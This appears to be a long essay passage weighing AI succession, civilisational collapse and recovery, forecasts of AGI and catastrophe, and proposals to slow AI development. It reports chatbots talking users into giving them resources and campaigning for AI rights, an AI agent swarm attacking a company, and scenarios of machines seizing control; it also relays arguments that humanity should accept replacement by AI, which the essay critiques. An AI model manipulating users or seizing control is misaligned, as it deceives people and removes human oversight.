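Some people in the AI industry would be content to lose this competition. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* discusses an essay by David A. Price that calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn from rewards, argues that succession to AI is inevitable and that people shouldn't resist it. Truthdig quotes him saying that the machines may "displace us from existence". He compares AIs to children, whom parents guide for a while and then allow to become their own beings.

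Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants companies to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. In 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He held another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that when a speaker there suggested AI could remain a tool for people, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

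The fact that something is inevitable is a poor reason to welcome it. If nobody could prevent succession, resisting it would make no difference. Sutton's advice to welcome succession matters only if resistance might work, and in that case succession isn't inevitable.

The comparison with children is better, because most parents hope their children will outlive them and do things they couldn't. But they don't hope their children will get rid of them. It also matters what the machines would inherit. Language models learn from human writing, so they take in far more human culture than the robots of 1988 did, but a machine could still learn to write beautifully about kindness without caring about anyone.

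Supporters of succession also argue that valuing humans over machines because of what each is made of is a prejudice, like racism. They are right that if a machine can suffer, its suffering matters. That is a reason to care about machines too, but it doesn't follow that people should let machines replace them.

### Kulveit's criticism and the replies

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) to try to explain why the idea of AI replacing humanity attracts people. He argues that most people who work on advanced AI have heard it might destroy humanity, but also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that replacement would be noble or inevitable relieves this tension, so the belief can spread through the industry whether or not it is true. He expects the pressure to adopt this belief to grow as AI improves, and thinks chatbots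 may add to it by claiming to be conscious or talking about partnership between humans and AI.

The explanation is plausible, but it can't show that the belief is false, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it does. Richard Ngo replied that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write nearly the same post about people who worry about AI safety. Another reader wondered whether expecting doom might itself be comforting, since nobody can blame you for failing to prevent a near-certain disaster. Kulveit said he had some similar concerns about beliefs in doom, but he still thought careful reasoning explained little of successionism's spread, because almost no philosophers endorse the forms he described.

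Kulveit's direct objections, which he put in an appendix, are stronger. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He also argues that today's humans have no right to make that choice for everyone who might live later, and that they don't understand consciousness or value well enough to know what they would be destroying. But he allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over. One reader thought this conceded too much, because most people wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle to nothing even if humans were already as wise as they could be.

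*Alignment and Succession* argues against the idea that successors would simply have more of whatever makes humans valuable. It imagines someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones, promising more of every quality you say you love in the real one, such as greenness or liveliness. The essay makes the same argument against abstract definitions of value. If complexity is what matters, measured by the length of the shortest program that could describe a thing, then random noise is the most valuable thing there is, and if entropy matters, the ideal universe is a cloud of gas.

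This is a good argument against maximising a single number, but a weaker one against every possible successor. One reader replied that a forest could be improved with trees the size of redwoods, more kinds of animals and no ticks, and that he would be delighted to walk in it. Another defended Faggella, who calls what matters "potentia". This reader interprets Faggella as asking what kind of process should shape the future, without assuming that AIs must replace humans.

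The essay's own remedy is "a certain territoriality", meaning that people may defend their place in the world without first proving that nothing better could fill it. A critic answered that AIs could claim the same right and take the universe for themselves. That doesn't seem to follow, because a right to keep your home doesn't include a right to take your neighbour's. But the critic also pointed out that people could lose their place without anyone violating their property rights, and territoriality offers little protection against that.

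### Three test cases

Whether succession would be a loss depends on what people think matters. Three imagined futures illustrate the different possibilities. In gradual enhancement, parents freely choose small improvements for their children, and after several centuries nobody resembles people today. In the unconscious future, machines do brilliant science and run a huge economy but feel nothing, and the last humans die of old age after agreeing to have no children. In the forced future, machines with richer and happier lives than ours sterilise all humans against their will.

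| If this is all that matters | Gradual enhancement | Unconscious future | Forced future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Conscious experience | Gain, if posthuman lives are better | Total loss | Gain, if it outweighs people's suffering |
| Inherited human values | Depends how far they drift | Loss, unless machines without feelings can carry them on | Loss, if respect for others is among them |
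| Consent | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Survival of the human species | Loss | Loss | Loss |

Yacobi asks whether the survival of humans or of intelligence matters more, and he accepts posthumans for the sake of intelligence. By that standard alone, the unconscious future would be acceptable, although nobody would be there to enjoy or notice what the machines achieve. Consciousness is a better standard, but on its own it could justify the forced future. Most people would reject that future for the same reason that a happy family may not kill a less happy one and take its house.

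Requiring consent would rule out a forced replacement, but people might still agree to be replaced by unconscious machines because they wrongly believed the machines were conscious. Persuasive machines could also win agreement that people would not have given after careful thought. Kulveit notes that some chatbots already talk users into giving them resources and campaigning for AI rights, and he warns against mistaking better persuasion for better moral philosophy. Faggella's definition of a worthy successor as one you would gladly prefer also seems to require consent. But eight billion people are unlikely to agree, and a clever enough machine might make people prefer it.

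If we value only the survival of our species, gradual enhancement is the same kind of loss as forced replacement. That seems wrong if our descendants still care about much of what we care about.

Yacobi points out that hunger, ageing and the knowledge of death shape human imagination and compassion, and he worries that beings without bodies would never mature emotionally. Competition could also push parents to enhance their children more than they would like. If enhanced children got all the best jobs, a parent who preferred to leave her child unaltered might not feel free to do so. Each generation could then agree to a small change, and together these changes could lead to a future that none of them would have chosen.

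In a succession that most people could accept, the successors would have to be conscious, live good lives and keep much of what humans value, and people would have to agree to the change without pressure or deception. Gradual enhancement could meet these conditions. A handover to artificial minds might meet them one day, but nobody can currently tell whether it would, because there is no accepted test for machine consciousness. A system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

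Hendrycks argues that even people who want to fill the universe with machine minds should be patient. He estimates that each year of slower AI development would put at most a few more galaxies beyond their descendants' reach. If a billion galaxies are within reach and each year of delay loses three, a century's delay would lose 300, or 0.00003 percent of the total. Even by these people's own standard, that delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an empty or miserable future by more than about three in ten million.

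## Recovery after a collapse

Altering embryos, copying brains and building machines that can replace people all require laboratories, power stations and chip factories. If civilisation collapsed first, the survivors would have to rebuild these before they could create any successors. They might manage it, or civilisation might rise and fall repeatedly, as in the last of Treder's outcomes. They might also live without industry for as long as the species lasts, or die out.

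### Enough survivors

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considered whether a collapse would kill everyone within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government failing together for more than six months, which is far more severe than Tainter's definition requires. She worked through three cases.

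| Share of people who die at first | Other damage | Survivors | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | The same, plus biological weapons | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The species could in principle recover from far fewer, since 100 to 1,000 people have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the world. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, for example, descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

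Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If there are *n* groups and each has a chance *q* of dying out, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them die out is

*q*^*n*

If there are 800 groups of 10,000 people and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 people, the chance is 45 percent.

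As with Manheim's farms, the result depends on whether failures are independent. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills every group, such as a disease that persists in wild animals, the risk of extinction is at least 5 percent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez accepts that shared dangers would raise her figures. She worries about a war that leaves only a small region habitable, such as part of Australia, where one more shock could kill everybody.

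The evidence behind these judgements is thin. Luisa Rodriguez reports spending no more than ten hours on any part of the problem, yet she may have studied the question for longer than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

### Food without industry

In Rodriguez's mildest case, 4 billion people survive the disaster, and shops and warehouses hold enough to support them for several months to a year. She expects them to fight over these supplies until only 10 to 100 million are left, so almost as many people would die in the aftermath as in the disaster itself. The remaining stocks might then last a decade or more, which would give people time to learn to farm. She cites estimates that the Earth can support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, but perhaps 3 billion people who farm skilfully by traditional methods and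 eat little meat.

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how much food farms would produce after a worldwide loss of electricity. They fitted a statistical model to maps of present-day yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and farm machinery, then used it to predict yields without those inputs. In the first year of their scenario, farmers still have diesel and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser. After that, they have no fuel, pesticides or artificial fertiliser, and their only fertiliser is manure from the cattle that pull their ploughs.

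| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

These four crops provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. Farmers now feed much of the maize and soybeans to animals, so people could make up part of the loss by eating those crops directly. The heaviest losses, up to 75 percent, are in parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia. African yields fall by only about 26 percent on average, because many African farmers use few industrial inputs today.

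The true losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out improved seed varieties for lack of data, and they assume that some transport still works. Their figures are yields per hectare, so the total harvest would fall further if people couldn't work all the land by hand. The model also compares farms that have tractors with farms that don't, but a farmer in Iowa who loses a tractor has neither the oxen nor the experience of a farmer who has always ploughed with them. Finally, the model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which suggests that it doesn't always separate causes well.

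Complexity makes this stage of recovery harder. Most Romans could farm, but most people today could not feed themselves without a working economy. Physical fitness and good equipment may not be enough. More than 100 trained explorers on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived well because they knew how to hunt there. But Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people live by subsistence farming. If half of humanity died and only a tenth of the remaining subsistence farmers could carry on, more than 50 million people would still know how to grow their own food.

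### Books, scrap and lost skills

Complexity also leaves survivors with far more to work from than their ancestors had. Rodriguez examined whether survivors could rebuild industry in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022. The first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years to develop, for example, but survivors could take a long screw from an abandoned lathe and use it to cut more. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

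Survivors would also have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, of which some 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Paper in those regions could last for centuries. Even a little scientific knowledge would be valuable. For example, people who know about germs know to boil their water, and a mixture of sugar, salt and clean water saves many patients with severe diarrhoea.

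But examples and books don't guarantee that people keep a skill. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. In *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront*, Nell Watson points out that much present knowledge exists only in people's memories or on media that survivors couldn't read. She recommends storing documentation for several generations of technology. This would help with the problem Manheim raised, since people who couldn't restart the latest machines could build older ones.

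Skills that only a few specialists have would be in most danger. If a share *s* of the population survives at random, the chance that everyone with a particular skill dies is (1 − *s*)^*k*, where *k* is the number who had it. When one person in 10,000 survives, this gives:

| People with the skill before the disaster | Chance that none of them survives |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
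| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% |

If only 800,000 people, about one in 10,000, survived a collapse, farming and carpentry would be safe. But if making a computer chip takes five skills, each known by a different 10,000 people before the collapse, the chance that at least one person with each skill survives is only about 10 percent. Those five people would then have to find one another among survivors scattered around the world. In a milder collapse that a tenth of the population survived, even a skill that only 100 people had would almost certainly survive.

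Skills can fade later too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, so a craft keeps its quality only if a few pupils do better. If each pupil has a 1 percent chance of doing better, at least one in a group of 1,000 almost certainly will, but in a group of 20 the chance that anyone will is only 18 percent. A small group could therefore lose much of what its founders knew within a few generations, before it had any use for the more advanced books.

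### Energy and metals

Survivors would probably find metals easier to get than sulphur, because cities already contain huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. Some of the steel would rust, but survivors could melt down the rest of the metal instead of finding ore. Sulphur, which people need for fertiliser and many other chemicals, would be harder to get than when societies first industrialised. Miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to extract sulphur from pyrite, which takes more chemistry.

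Fuel is different because burned coal can't be reused. Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains for another industrial revolution. Her example is the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Its coal is close enough to the surface to reach without advanced technology. But the mine's present output depends on giant machines, and survivors in Africa or South America could not easily use coal from Wyoming. If the collapse came in 200 years, such deposits might also have been mined out already.

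The philosopher MacAskill (2022) makes an exception for a world that has used up all its fossil fuels. He cites Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook on rebuilding civilisation and concludes in an essay that reindustrialising without these fuels would be difficult. If so, people have a reason besides climate change to leave easily mined coal in the ground.

Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter and is renewable, but it needs a lot of land. As a rule of thumb, an acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. Replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken about 50 million acres, nearly the whole area of Great Britain. A small population surrounded by regrown forest would have more room, at least at first.

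Survivors could generate electricity from wind and water. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. That would run many lights and workshops, but it is only a little over half of annual US energy use per person. Survivors might therefore build a modest electrical society without coal but still struggle to make steel and cement on a large scale.

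### Institutions and time

Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so people would probably take it up again wherever the climate allowed. But the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song dynasty China came close, and that a growing market was almost enough. Others think Britain's combination of coal, colonies, high wages and scientific culture was rare.

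Rodriguez starts from the roughly 10,000 years between the beginnings of farming and industry. In a pessimistic version, she assumes people were lucky to industrialise so soon and that the average wait would be 90,000 years. She then guesses how much faster or slower each condition would make a second attempt.

| Condition after the collapse | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and salvage | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
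| Knowledge from books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors together makes recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development. Recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic version.

Most of the estimated speed comes from her guess about institutions, which she calls very speculative. Without that guess, the combined multiplier ranges from about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could be slower than the first industrialisation. She expects institutions to last because modern governments still resemble early Roman ones. But collapse by definition destroys much of a society's organisation. People might still believe in property rights and experiments, which are easy to remember, long before they could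 afford courts and universities again.

She then compares the time needed with the risk that a natural disaster ends the species first. Her figures fit a simple formula. If recovery takes *M* years on average and the yearly risk of extinction is *r*, and both events strike at random, the chance that recovery comes first is

1/(1 + *rM*)

The survival record of our genus, *Homo*, suggests that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone shows only that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year.

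| Average time to recover | Chance of recovery, risk of 1 in 870,000 | Chance of recovery, risk of 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% |
| 3,300 years | 99.6% | 81% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 32% |

Her headline range of 97 to 99.99 percent uses the lower of the two risk rates. That is reasonable for natural dangers, because both rates are upper limits and the longer record gives the tighter one. But the formula assumes that people will recover if they survive long enough. If there were a 20 percent chance that lack of fuel or a hotter climate made industry permanently impossible, the chance of recovery could not exceed 80 percent, however low the risk from natural dangers.

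When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and that she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote it. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

Other writers provide less independent support than they may seem to. Her draft relies heavily on Dartnell's work and on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who later wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). MacAskill advised her and also cites Dartnell. They could therefore all make the same mistake, such as being too hopeful about what people can learn from books.

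### Could the cycle go on forever?

A civilisation that recovered might collapse again. Bostrom argues that this cycle is unlikely to continue indefinitely, because its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, whatever its institutions and whatever it did to counteract the cause, without ever killing everyone. Over many cycles, he expects one civilisation to become stable or posthuman, or one collapse to cause extinction.

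He gives no probabilities, but if each round had a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction or lasting escape, the share of civilisations still cycling after *n* rounds would be 0.9^*n*, or about 12 percent after 20 rounds. Even with a much smaller chance, the cycle would almost certainly end eventually, as long as the chance did not keep shrinking.

Resource depletion could reduce this chance each round. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises this possibility with a parable about an apple tree. Each civilisation uses up the most accessible resources, so the next one finds it harder to get back to the same level. Old books help, but only up to the level the previous civilisation reached. The table compares a constant 10 percent chance with one that starts at 10 percent and falls by a fifth each round.

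| Rounds | Still cycling, constant chance | Still cycling, shrinking chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 71% |
| 10 | 35% | 63% |
| 20 | 12% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% |

In the second case, about 60 percent of civilisations neither escape the cycle nor die out during it. But they probably wouldn't keep rising and falling indefinitely. If each round used half of the remaining accessible coal, only about 3 percent would be left after five rounds, and people might no longer be able to industrialise. They would then live as farmers until some natural disaster killed them.

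Depletion therefore weakens Bostrom's calculation. It makes a permanent loss of industry more likely, but it does not make endless industrial cycles likely. Bostrom quickly dismisses permanent loss because he finds it hard to think of a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. He may be right about the first collapse. Rodriguez also thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but she is much less sure that there are enough to rebuild many times.

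### Better or worse values

A rebuilt civilisation might be as advanced as ours and still be a worse place to live. One reason to worry about collapse, according to the EA Forum page on the fragile world hypothesis, is that the civilisation that follows might have much less benign values. The first years after a collapse could push values in that direction. If armed groups seized the remaining food, as Rodriguez expects, the survivors who founded new states might include many who had gained from violence. Without engines, landowners would also have more to gain from forced labour.

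Other survivors would have taken no part in the fighting. If a war ruined the industrial north, many of them would be subsistence farmers in Africa and other less damaged places, and the new civilisation would grow largely from their customs. There's no general reason to expect those customs to be worse than ours. Kemp's examples also show that ordinary people can gain when an oppressive state falls. A society that remembered a nuclear war might also take more care to prevent another.

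Survivors might reject technology altogether, but Rodriguez doubts that this would last. Every group would have to refuse it for as long as the species survived, and any group that adopted it would gain better food and weapons. Today, 26 countries ban genetically modified crops while others grow them. Survivors could more easily avoid a particular technology, for example by industrialising with water power instead of coal.

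The length of the recovery also matters. After a century, people would still have their great-grandparents' stories and perhaps their laws. After 3,000 years, their values might have little in common with ours, but values would probably have changed just as much in that time without a collapse.

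## Which outcome would come first

The order of collapse and succession matters even to someone who expects both eventually. A collapse would delay succession, but if succession came first, machines or posthumans would have to deal with any later collapse.

Statisticians call such events competing risks, as when a patient has two diseases and either could kill her first. Suppose collapse has a constant chance *c* of happening in any year and succession a constant chance *s*. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is e^(−(*c* + *s*)*t*). Multiplying this by *c* and adding up over all future years gives the chance that collapse comes first:

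*c*/(*c* + *s*)

If *c* is 0.1 percent and *s* is 1 percent, the chance that collapse comes first is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. The first event comes after 91 years on average, and there is a one-in-three chance that neither happens within a century. The chance that collapse comes first depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so if both were ten times lower, it would still be 9 percent, but the average wait would be 909 years.

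### Rates that change and affect each other

Both rates are likely to change. If succession were impossible for the next 50 years and then had a 1 percent chance each year, the chance that collapse comes first would rise from 9 to about 14 percent. If succession were possible from the start but the yearly risk of collapse rose to 1 percent after 50 years, as Manheim's hypothesis might suggest, that chance would rise to 33 percent.

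The rates also affect each other, because AI needs much of the infrastructure whose failure could cause a collapse. LePoire notes in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that as chips became more complex and expensive to make, fewer companies could make the most advanced ones. TSMC now makes most of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. An earthquake or a war in Taiwan could delay AI development for years without causing a collapse. Existing AI systems would keep running on their current chips as long as the power grid worked, but companies would struggle to build bigger systems.

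Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of an interruption like this, that it lasts ten years on average, and that succession can't happen during it. The chance that collapse comes first then rises only from 9 to 11 percent. But an event that cut off the supply of chips would probably damage other industries too. If the risk of collapse is ten times higher during an interruption, the chance that collapse comes first rises to 22 percent. In this example, the delay to AI matters much less than the higher risk of collapse.

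AI could also change the risk of collapse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries about a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be less than 1 percent of a year's world output, far from a collapse, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if safeguards don't improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that AI is also likely to be one of the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or misuse.

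In the invented example below, highly capable AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving each year. Succession can happen only after that, with a 2 percent chance each year. The risk of collapse is 0.1 percent a year until the AI arrives.

| Yearly risk of collapse after capable AI arrives | Chance that collapse comes before succession |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 35% |

### What forecasters expect

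In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. About half were experts, mostly on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. The institute published the results in 2023 in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

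| Median forecast | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

They disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and superforecasters at about 2 percent, according to the institute's post on AI risk. Few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid them for persuading others.

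The best recent survey on when advanced AI will arrive is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that does at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

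The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. Journalists could easily omit that condition and write that "experts expect AGI by 2050".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, machines take over AI research before the end of 2027, although the group's members have given later median forecasts. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes two of the group's milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. The second is fairly close to what the institute calls AGI.

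Recent evidence gives some reason to favour the earlier dates. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions from its tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, but both had underestimated AI progress. Still, accuracy on three-year questions is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AI timelines* finds that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

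Estimates of very unlikely events can also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds gave figures about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed this out, and an institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants.

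### Why the forecasts don't fit the formula

A 9 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.12 percent a year, and a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 to about 2.1 percent a year. At those rates, the formula would give collapse about a 5 percent chance of coming first.

But a catastrophe in the tournament's sense, like devastation in Bostrom's sense, need not be a collapse. The arrival of AGI is also not the same as succession, because people could still decide what an AI system worked on and when to switch it off, even if it outperformed every accountant and lawyer.

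A single event could also be both a catastrophe and a succession, for example if machines seized control and killed a billion people. The forecasters don't treat the two as independent. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2 percent. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they put it at 1 percent.

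The 5 percent is therefore closer to the chance that a disaster kills a tenth of humanity before AGI arrives. Even as an estimate of that, it is probably too high, because the 9 percent includes disasters that AGI itself might cause. The forecasts suggest that very capable AI is likely to arrive before a global catastrophe, but they give little evidence about how long people would then stay in control.

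### A plateau, or a decision to stop growing

As with the risk of collapse alone, a society can avoid both events for good only if both yearly rates keep falling fast enough.

LePoire thinks technological change may slow down by itself, as growth in particular fields often does. World population growth, for example, accelerated for more than 10,000 years before it peaked at about 2.2 percent a year in the 1960s. A slower pace would help with the hidden weaknesses that worry Manheim, because people would have more time to test inventions before everyone depends on them.

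A plateau would hold without any agreement if further progress became too difficult or expensive, because no rival could get ahead. But technological progress in general could slow while AI kept improving, so a plateau might arrive too late to prevent succession. Even during a plateau, people would have to keep existing systems running and prevent wars.

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022), Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett apply the city growth model to whole planets and suggest a more deliberate way to stop. A civilisation heading for "burnout", when it fails to innovate in time, can instead have a "homeostatic awakening" and choose stability and well-being over endless growth. To survive, it must discover that it is heading for burnout and then work out how to change course before burnout arrives.

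Wong and Bartlett say that when the model's exponent *β* is between 1 and 2, a civilisation could in theory keep innovating before each deadline forever, because the intervals between deadlines add up to infinity. This is true if the population grows by the same amount in each cycle, but not if it doubles each time, as in the earlier example of a growing city. They acknowledge that their hypothesis has no direct evidence yet.

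They describe three partial awakenings: the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the reduction in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling. These show that countries can agree to stop something harmful. But manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals, whaling was already declining, and the nuclear powers kept enough warheads to deter one another. None of these countries had to give up economic growth or a decisive military advantage.

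Wong and Bartlett also mention Bhutan, whose government pursues "Gross National Happiness" instead of maximum output, though they accept that it may be a special case. Bhutan has fewer than a million people and doesn't try to match the armies of India or China. A great power would worry that its rivals would overtake it if it stopped growing, so it would probably stop only if they did too and it could check that they had.

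### Simplifying to survive

Tainter's Byzantine example is more encouraging on this point. In the seventh century the empire lost Syria and Egypt, two of its richest regions, and could no longer afford its army. In Tainter's account, the government cut soldiers' pay and settled them on land in return for military service, so that much of the army fed itself. With fewer taxes to collect and fewer salaries to pay, the administration could shrink. Historians disagree about how early and how deliberately the government gave soldiers land. But the empire survived, and by the early eleventh century it had regained a good deal of territory.

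Competition helped keep this simplification in place. Soldiers who farmed near the frontier had their own land to defend, and they cost the treasury much less than a fully paid army. Tainter argues that states can't cut back while their rivals keep spending, but Byzantium suggests they can if the simpler arrangement defends the country at least as well for the money.

The simplification was hardly planned, though, since the government acted only after huge losses. A modern state couldn't copy it, because most of its people live in cities and don't know how to farm. But it could simplify parts of its economy in ways that also make it harder to attack, for example by relying more on small power stations that can run independently. This would make collapse less likely but do little to prevent succession.

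### Slowing AI by agreement

According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

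Amodei went further in his September essay. He proposed that AI companies first admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that an agreement with authoritarian governments be sought last. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make it safer. The heads of rival companies supported him, but Donald Trump refused to slow down and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

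In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for laws that include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new, significantly more capable model can help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

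These measures would cause only short delays. Lifland's model predicts that the 60- to 90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, though he calls both figures highly uncertain. The 14-day period would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively if Anthropic maintained it. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low.

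A country that slows down alone will fall behind if the delay is longer than its lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The waiting period fits within that lead, but the extra year or two he hoped for in September would use up most of it or exceed it. For a delay that long, China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it couldn't get enough chips.

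Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Lifland's case for a pause is much stronger if the safety work does take many years, but nobody yet knows how long it will take.

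Other critics ask who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that the leading companies would write rules to keep out competitors. These are good reasons to give the power to a public body that answers to courts and legislators, but weaker reasons to leave the race alone, since each company would then still be judging its own risks.

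Slowing AI would also make collapse more likely to come first. In the opening example, halving the yearly chance of succession from 1 to 0.5 percent raises the chance that collapse comes first from 9 to 17 percent. But the chance that either happens within a century falls from 67 to 45 percent, so the world is safer even though collapse makes up a larger share of the remaining risk. The extra time would be even more valuable if people used some of it to repair power grids and build up stocks of food.

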